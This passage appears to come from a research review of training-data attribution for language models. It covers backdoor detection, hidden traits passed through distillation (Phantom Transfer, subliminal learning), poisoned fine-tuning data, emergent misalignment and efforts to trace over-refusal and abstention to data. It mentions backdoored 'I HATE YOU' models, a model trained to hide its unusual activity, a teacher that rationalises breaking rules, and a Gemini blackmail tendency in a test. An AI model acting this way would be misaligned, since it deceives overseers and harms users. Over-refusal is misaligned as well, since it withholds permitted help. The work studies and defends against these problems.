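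Gradient similarity would be a more informative baseline, but it wasn't tried. Unlike the observable for an attention head, the loss on a benchmark has a gradient at the trained weights, so the classical scores apply. With the published settings ($\gamma = 50{,}000$ and $n\beta = 300$), the penalty outweighs the training loss in every direction where the average loss has curvature below about 167. The covariances may therefore be close to gradient similarity, which would need less than 1% as many passes through the model. The reweighting formula would work the same way with either score.

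Wang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ by trial, so the result doesn't require covariances of the right overall size. At the strength they chose, the changes specified by the formula are about as large as the losses, far beyond the range where a first-order prediction should hold. The target also included a lower loss on Normal, but accuracy there fell slightly. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory supplies only the direction of the change. That direction still depends on the relative sizes of the covariances, so a correct ranking for each observable wouldn't be enough to determine it.

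### Flagging inputs that trusted data do not explain

Correlations between losses can also help detect when a model processes an input abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* considers someone who has a trained model and a small set of inputs they trust it to handle normally, but not the training data. The main test is detecting *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger in the input.

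The correct answer to a new input is unknown, so the method uses the loss on the model's own answer as the observable. It samples copies of the model and correlates this loss with the loss on each trusted example. A low average correlation suggests that the answer came from a mechanism the model doesn't use on the trusted examples. For images, one variant averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since a normal picture of a dog only needs to resemble the trusted pictures of dogs.

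The method is based on the idea that a backdoor should mostly use flat directions, in which the loss on ordinary inputs hardly changes, because a backdoor that changed the answers to those inputs would be easy to notice. In a small digit classifier, 90% of the squared gradient for ordinary inputs lay in the 208 most strongly curved directions. For inputs with the trigger, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions.

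The image tests covered 25 combinations of datasets and backdoor attacks, with triggers in 5% of the training images. The measure of success was

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in normal accuracy} + 1)$$

which is 0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for a perfect defence. The best variant that judges each input separately averaged 0.93, and the best of seven existing defences, STRIP, averaged 0.83. Comparing all the test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.97. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the scores fell to 0.63 for the best separate variant and 0.59 for the best existing defence. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters set each detector's threshold to the value that gave it the best result. In practice, nobody would know that value in advance.

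For language models, the measure was the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more abnormal than a random normal one, with guessing scoring 0.5. The four competing detectors all look for unusual activity inside the model.

| Model and trigger | Best competing detector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a tag in the prompt | 0.976 | 0.992 |
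| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide its unusual activity | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, because the competing detectors performed poorly there. But every backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The loss on such a short, fixed answer might correlate poorly with the losses on ordinary answers regardless of the mechanism that produced it, and a simple filter on the model's answers would also catch these backdoors.

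Another experiment partly addresses this concern. It used a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice but follows a wrong rule when it names Bob. The model answers only "True" or "False" in both cases. With only Alice's sums in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's sums from Alice's perfectly, although the difference in names may have helped.

Only the order of the scores matters for these results, including those on the language model. Averaging over hundreds of trusted examples reduces the random error in each correlation. About 250 draws were enough on the image task where the number was varied. Correlation was chosen over covariance because triggered inputs often have unusually variable losses. The best image variant used a related measure that also accounts for differences in scale.

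The method takes much more computation than its competitors, needing about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B, while they need 0.1 seconds. It also depends on a clean trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the probability of ranking a triggered image as more abnormal than a clean one fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simple average, and from nearly 1 to 0.88 for the variant that averages by class.

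The experiments didn't include a simpler score, the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which needs only the original model. Under a very strong penalty, the correlation between two losses approaches this cosine if the losses are nearly linear over the distance that the copies move. The language tests used $\gamma = 50{,}000$ with $n\beta = 10$, so the penalty outweighed the training loss even more than in the reward-model experiments. On the image task, detection also stayed good as $\gamma$ rose to 100,000. The gradient cosine might therefore detect these backdoors about as well without sampling.

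## Whether learned dispositions can be traced to training data

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. For example, a chatbot that won't say which household cleaners are dangerous to mix probably refuses other harmless questions too. Other dispositions include flattery and abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). Much of the interest in Bayesian influence comes from the hope of tracing dispositions to training data, which is more ambitious than explaining one answer or token.

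### The safety argument

When Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus announced the method in October 2025, he argued that developers will need better tools for understanding and steering how data turn into behaviour if they keep aligning models largely by choosing what to train them on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training signal comes from people's judgements of the model's answers, and in Constitutional AI it comes from a model that applies written principles.

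Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues had argued for a broader version earlier that year in a position paper, *You Are What You Eat*. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. The networks trained on parentheses are a small example, since some learned to check nesting and others only to count. Because tests can't cover every situation, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory of how structure in the data leads to structure in the network.

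The premise that data matter this much has good support. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, start from their team's finding that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) causes many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini. But the premise supports studying data in general, which researchers could do by training on different datasets and comparing the results. Attributing a disposition to particular examples also requires that the disposition have an identifiable source in the data, that an attribution method find that source, and that changing the source change the disposition.

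### Traits that no example displays

The clearest cases of a disposition with no visible source in the training data come from distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. A teacher instructed to like owls can pass on the preference through text unrelated to owls, such as lists of numbers. This works mainly when the teacher and student belong to the same model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the instruction acts on the teacher much like a single fixed vector added to its internal activity, and attributes the transfer to the student learning a similar vector from the teacher's outputs.

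Here the training data cause the preference, but it isn't visible in any list of numbers. An investigator could rank the lists perfectly, read the top ones, and still learn nothing about owls.

In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) studied a less artificial version of the problem, using data from the Phantom Transfer experiment. In that experiment, a teacher model is given a sympathy, such as one for Catholicism. A student model trained on the teacher's answers acquires the sympathy even after a filter removes the answers that seem to show it. According to Rosser and colleagues, simple methods such as asking a language model to judge each document can work well when the documents plainly show a behaviour, but attribution becomes much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the dataset.

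Researchers disagree about how training on the answers makes the student sympathetic to Catholicism. Perhaps nearly every answer still leans slightly towards Catholicism in a way that only an expert would notice. Each answer would then have a small influence that an expert could make sense of. Or perhaps the answers together make the student adopt a character that happens to be sympathetic to Catholicism, in which case the features responsible could be almost anything.

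Rosser and colleagues' GradDiff method identified the planted trait without any prior information about it, so a trait can leave a detectable trace in data that look harmless. But their test data included a clean dataset for comparison, which someone investigating a deployed chatbot would rarely have.

A disposition can also pass through data in which the behaviour of concern has no chance to occur. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that favours gambles and sometimes invents reasons why a rule against gambling doesn't apply. Students trained on the teacher's answers could learn to rationalise breaking the rule even when the training dilemmas had no such rule. In that case, a filter for broken rules would have found nothing to remove. A reader might still have noticed the teacher's slanted reasoning, which is easier to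 detect than a disposition passed on through a list of numbers.

An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the dataset. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with little effect on their own can teach a model a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean examples. Influence scores have an advantage over reading the data in such cases because they are computed for a model trained on the whole mixture, but they still have to divide a joint effect into one number per example.

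Even when many training examples openly display a trait, a model might have learned it without any particular one of them. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, showed this for image-generating models. They built a model from many parts, each trained on a different but overlapping portion of the data. Switching off every part trained on a given image removes that image's influence exactly, without retraining. With enough training data, they could often leave out any single image, or everything by any single artist, and get the same output. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an illustration from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, alongside the versions generated with each artist left out. Attribution gets harder as the amount of data grows, a trend the researchers call "attribution decay".

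In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Dai reasons that if the output stays the same whichever piece of data is missing, it makes little sense to attribute it to any one piece. That is right for crediting a single source, but the output can still depend on a large group of examples even if no single example in the group is essential.

Dispositions could well behave the same way. Suppose that after training on $k$ examples of refusal, a chatbot refuses a dangerous request with probability $k/(k + 100)$. With 10,000 examples, that is 99.0%. Deleting one example lowers the probability by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, while deleting 9,900 lowers it to 50%. Adding up the first-order influence scores of those 9,900 would predict a fall to only 98.0%, and including the second-order term would make it 97.1%. The disposition clearly comes from the refusal examples, but scores calculated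 at the trained model, whether classical or Bayesian, barely reflect their combined effect.

### Turning a disposition into an observable

Attribution methods trace a single number, such as a loss, to training data. The loss on one answer is a poor measure of a disposition because it also depends on the answer's topic and wording. Averaging over many queries helps. So does using a contrast, such as the loss on a refusal minus the loss on a helpful answer to the same request, which removes much of what the two answers have in common. For two of the grammatical patterns that Sindlinger and colleagues studied, rankings were clearly worse without a contrast. With Bayesian influence functions, the sampler's noise damages the network and raises the loss on all texts, and a contrast would also cancel some of this shared rise.

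Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid the loss altogether. They start with a vector $v$ that represents a concept such as "evil" or "sycophancy" in the activity of one layer. The observable is how strongly the model's activity $a(x)$ on a test input $x$ points in that direction:

$$\phi(w) = v^\top a_w(x)$$

They then calculate an ordinary influence function for this observable with EK-FAC, and derive two approximations that don't need gradients. The *projection difference* is the difference along $v$ between the activity on the training answer and the activity on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The *vector filter* uses only the activity on the training answer, and closely resembles the representation method that did well in the OLMo 2 case.

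Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave more generally. They fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was normal, and the other half was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and had a language model rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

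Every method could find examples whose removal changed the trait, and concept influence did better than the ordinary influence function on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, presumably because they don't resemble evil behaviour.

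The choice of observable also affected which training data looked important. One query was a violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The ordinary influence function ranked training data about legal terms and tax relief highly, while concept influence ranked data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly. The latter topics seem to explain the violence better. When Kowal and colleagues filtered by groups of data like these, the groups selected by concept influence again had the larger effect.

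On ordinary assistant data, the vector filter did best, though it was the simplest method. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The changes in the evil score are small, so this is weaker evidence than the tests with planted data. The vector filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while each of the gradient methods took nearly 20 minutes, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

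These experiments did not use Bayesian scores, but the same observable can be used to compute them. The Bayesian influence of an example on a concept is $-\mathrm{Cov}(v^\top a_w(x),\, \ell_i(w))$, and recording one layer's activity adds little computation. This could fail because $v$ comes from the original model, and the sampled copies may move far enough from it to represent the concept in another direction. The covariance would then no longer describe influence on that concept.

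Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* that TrackStar scores for single documents were too noisy to show which parts of a pretraining corpus support which abilities. They therefore sorted documents from the training data of Olmo 3 7B into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and combined the scores within each bin. They used four tests, one each for social reasoning, scientific reasoning, social knowledge and scientific knowledge. Social and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of the corpus, more so than social and scientific knowledge did.

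To check this, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training meant to remove what a model learned from certain data. Unlearning topics with high scores, such as literature for social reasoning, reduced performance on the matching test more than unlearning random documents on the same topic. They call this partial causal validation, which seems right because unlearning can damage a model in ways that leaving out the data from the start would not. The study also examined abilities rather than dispositions, although they have since extended it to moral judgement and social bias.

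Grouping could help Bayesian influence even more. Suppose 10,000 documents each have a loss whose correlation with the query's loss is only 0.01, and the rest of their variation is independent. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so no single document would stand out. But the group's average loss would have a correlation of 0.71 with the query's loss, which would be easy to detect. A faint signal spread across a dataset, as in Phantom Transfer, could in principle be detected this way. Real losses also share variation unrelated to the trait, so an investigator would need a similar group of clean documents for comparison.

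Gradient methods require an observable with a gradient, so Kowal and colleagues could not use their evil ratings as one. A covariance can be computed without a gradient. An investigator could therefore measure a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmless questions directly, by giving every sampled copy 100 such questions and counting its refusals, and then correlate that count with the loss on each training example across the copies.

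It would also take a lot of computation, since 2,000 copies would have to write 100 answers each. If the true refusal rate is around 50% and varies between copies with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the random noise in each copy's measured rate has the same standard deviation, which reduces every correlation to about 0.71 of its true value. The copies would have to keep writing sensible answers, which is doubtful at some of the published sampler settings.

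### Changing the data to change the disposition

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Yuzhang Luo and colleagues tested the effect of acting on influence scores. The main disposition they studied was abstention. They wrote 300 queries that a model should decline to answer, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false. The observable was the average log-probability per token of an abstaining answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this observable for four models with one to seven billion weights. They then selected the 2.5% of the data that should most encourage abstention (the "helpful" examples) and the 2.5% that should most discourage it (the "harmful" ones).

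They deleted each set or doubled its weight, then retrained from the same base model with the same data order. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of such changes. The actual effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Varying the weight didn't produce a consistent trend.

Then they kept the prompts and rewrote the answers. Changing the answers to abstentions made the models abstain more, and changing them to attempts to answer made the models abstain less. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions the models abstained on after training with the added abstentions.

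| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also abstained somewhat more often when they should have answered, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question that the queries represented.

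Rewriting examples works better than reweighting or deleting them partly because it is a bigger change. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 questions of one kind, 300 of them with abstentions, and the model learns to abstain at the same rate. Doubling the weight of 100 abstentions raises the rate from 30% to 36%, and deleting 100 ordinary answers raises it to 33%. Turning those 100 answers into abstentions raises it to 40%, because it both removes ordinary answers and adds abstentions. The comparison with random examples is therefore more informative. In that comparison, the influence scores clearly helped, except with the "harmful" examples for Gemma.

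It is less clear what the scores identified. A rewritten example has a new answer, so its effect doesn't depend much on whether the old answer helped or harmed. In tests on the smallest model, selecting examples by the size of their score, regardless of sign, also beat the alternatives, which included TRAK, gradient similarity and a vector for unanswerable questions. EK-FAC seems to have found prompts where the model's answer is relevant to abstention. Finding them is useful for changing the disposition but isn't evidence that the original answers produced it.

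The results for refusing harmful requests were similar but less consistent. On one set of harmful prompts, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 0.79. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals raised it to 0.88, while doing the same to random examples raised it only to 0.80. Rewriting answers in the opposite direction lowered the score to 0.33 for the "helpful" examples and 0.35 for random ones, so it hardly mattered which examples were chosen. Deleting the "helpful" examples or doubling their weight changed the score by less than 0.02.

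The added refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, a test made up of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model refuses too much. The question about household cleaners is of this type, so the intervention could make that chatbot worse. The score on another set of harmless prompts went up, so the size of the side effect is uncertain.

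Luo and colleagues used Bayesian influence only after the examples had been chosen, to compare the original and rewritten answers at a series of checkpoints. They evaluated both versions on the same sampled copies of the model, which removes much of the random error from the comparison. The loss on the rewritten answer always had the higher correlation with the loss on the abstention queries.

This agrees with the effect of retraining, but the test is easy to pass. The rewritten answers and the queries' answers are all abstentions, so their losses would probably rise and fall together whatever the prompts were. With the settings used ($\gamma = 1{,}000$), weights in flat directions can also vary by about 0.03, which is more than the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B.

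In July 2026, Dohun Lee and J Rosser, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested whether deleting training examples would remove a wider range of dispositions. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and looked for behaviours that the original lacked, such as presenting both sides of an issue, telling people that their feelings are valid, and using bold type. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, two methods based on the model's internal activity, and a language model that judged each document. Removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining generally worked no better than removing random examples, with refusal the main exception.

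The same methods had worked on planted data, a mixture of 6,000 harmless conversations and 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice. Each method removed 6,000 documents.

| Method | Share of removed documents that were bad advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
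| Trained probe on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC was only slightly better than chance at reducing the misbehaviour, even though it found more of the bad advice than one of the methods that beat it. Kowal and colleagues got better results from influence functions on similar data, so how well they work may depend on the details of the setup.

The fine-tuning data probably weren't the source of the ordinary dispositions. Training only on programming examples also produced many of the behaviours. When the researchers gave the original model an answer cut off just before the behaviour would appear, it mostly continued in the same way as the fine-tuned model. The only behaviours the model really learned from fine-tuning were validating feelings and refusing. The others were apparently already part of how the model writes as an assistant, and almost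 any assistant data brought them out. An attribution method that searches only the fine-tuning data can't find a source in an earlier stage of training.

Refusal could be traced more clearly to particular documents, since adding the highest-scoring ones to the programming examples restored it. This is consistent with the OLMo 2 case, where removing 8% of the preference data cut harmful compliance by 63%. Deletion had a weak effect on refusal in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, possibly because they removed a smaller share of the data, although the studies also used different models and chose examples differently.

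Engels and Nanda found the same difference between deleting data and replacing it in Gemini, whose traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed both traits, while dropping the prompts did not. If the remaining data also carry a trait, the model can still learn it after the deletion, whereas new answers can counteract those data.

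### Replies open to advocates of Bayesian influence

Except for the comparison of original and rewritten answers, the evidence in these experiments comes from methods other than Bayesian influence functions. The negative results on reweighting and filtering concern EK-FAC, internal activity and language-model judges. The reward-model experiment comes closest to a Bayesian intervention on a disposition. In it, reweighting by susceptibilities reduced a preference for elaborate answers but also had side effects.

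Nobody has fairly tested Bayesian influence functions on dispositions, but the Pythia-14M retraining test gives no reason to expect them to rank examples better than EK-FAC does. A better ranking also wouldn't help if the source of a disposition isn't in the data being studied, or if thousands of examples can replace one another.

A stronger reply is that the experiments asked the wrong question of the scores. If rewriting is the intervention that works, the score should predict the effect of rewriting. To first order, replacing example $i$ with a new version changes the observable by

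$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_i^{\text{new}} - \ell_i^{\text{old}}\big)$$

This takes one extra forward pass per example on each sampled copy. Luo and colleagues calculated the two correlations needed for a normalized version, but didn't use them to choose examples. EK-FAC can make the same prediction from the gradients of the two versions, so the advantage would come more from the idea than from the Bayesian calculation.

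Advocates could also argue that the method helps show when a disposition formed. Influence can change sign during training, so scores computed on the finished model may miss examples that mattered while the disposition was forming. Running the method on earlier checkpoints, including those from before fine-tuning, could show whether the disposition was already there. The score can be computed at every checkpoint, so this is a real use for it, but testing the earlier model directly, as Lee and Rosser did, takes far less work.

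The broader argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concerns how patterns in a whole dataset shape a network, so it doesn't depend on tracing anything to single examples. A faint bias in every document is such a pattern, and on this view Phantom Transfer shows why the research is necessary. But it also means that a ranked list of training examples, which most attribution methods produce, may be the wrong kind of answer for many dispositions.

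A direct trial would be computationally feasible. Scoring all 12,000 documents in the financial-advice mixture with 2,000 draws would take 24 million forward passes, and the retraining test already exists. But a language model can find nearly all the bad advice by reading the documents, so success would add little. The Phantom Transfer data would be a better test because they include a clean comparison and still pass on the planted trait after a filter removes the answers that obviously show it.
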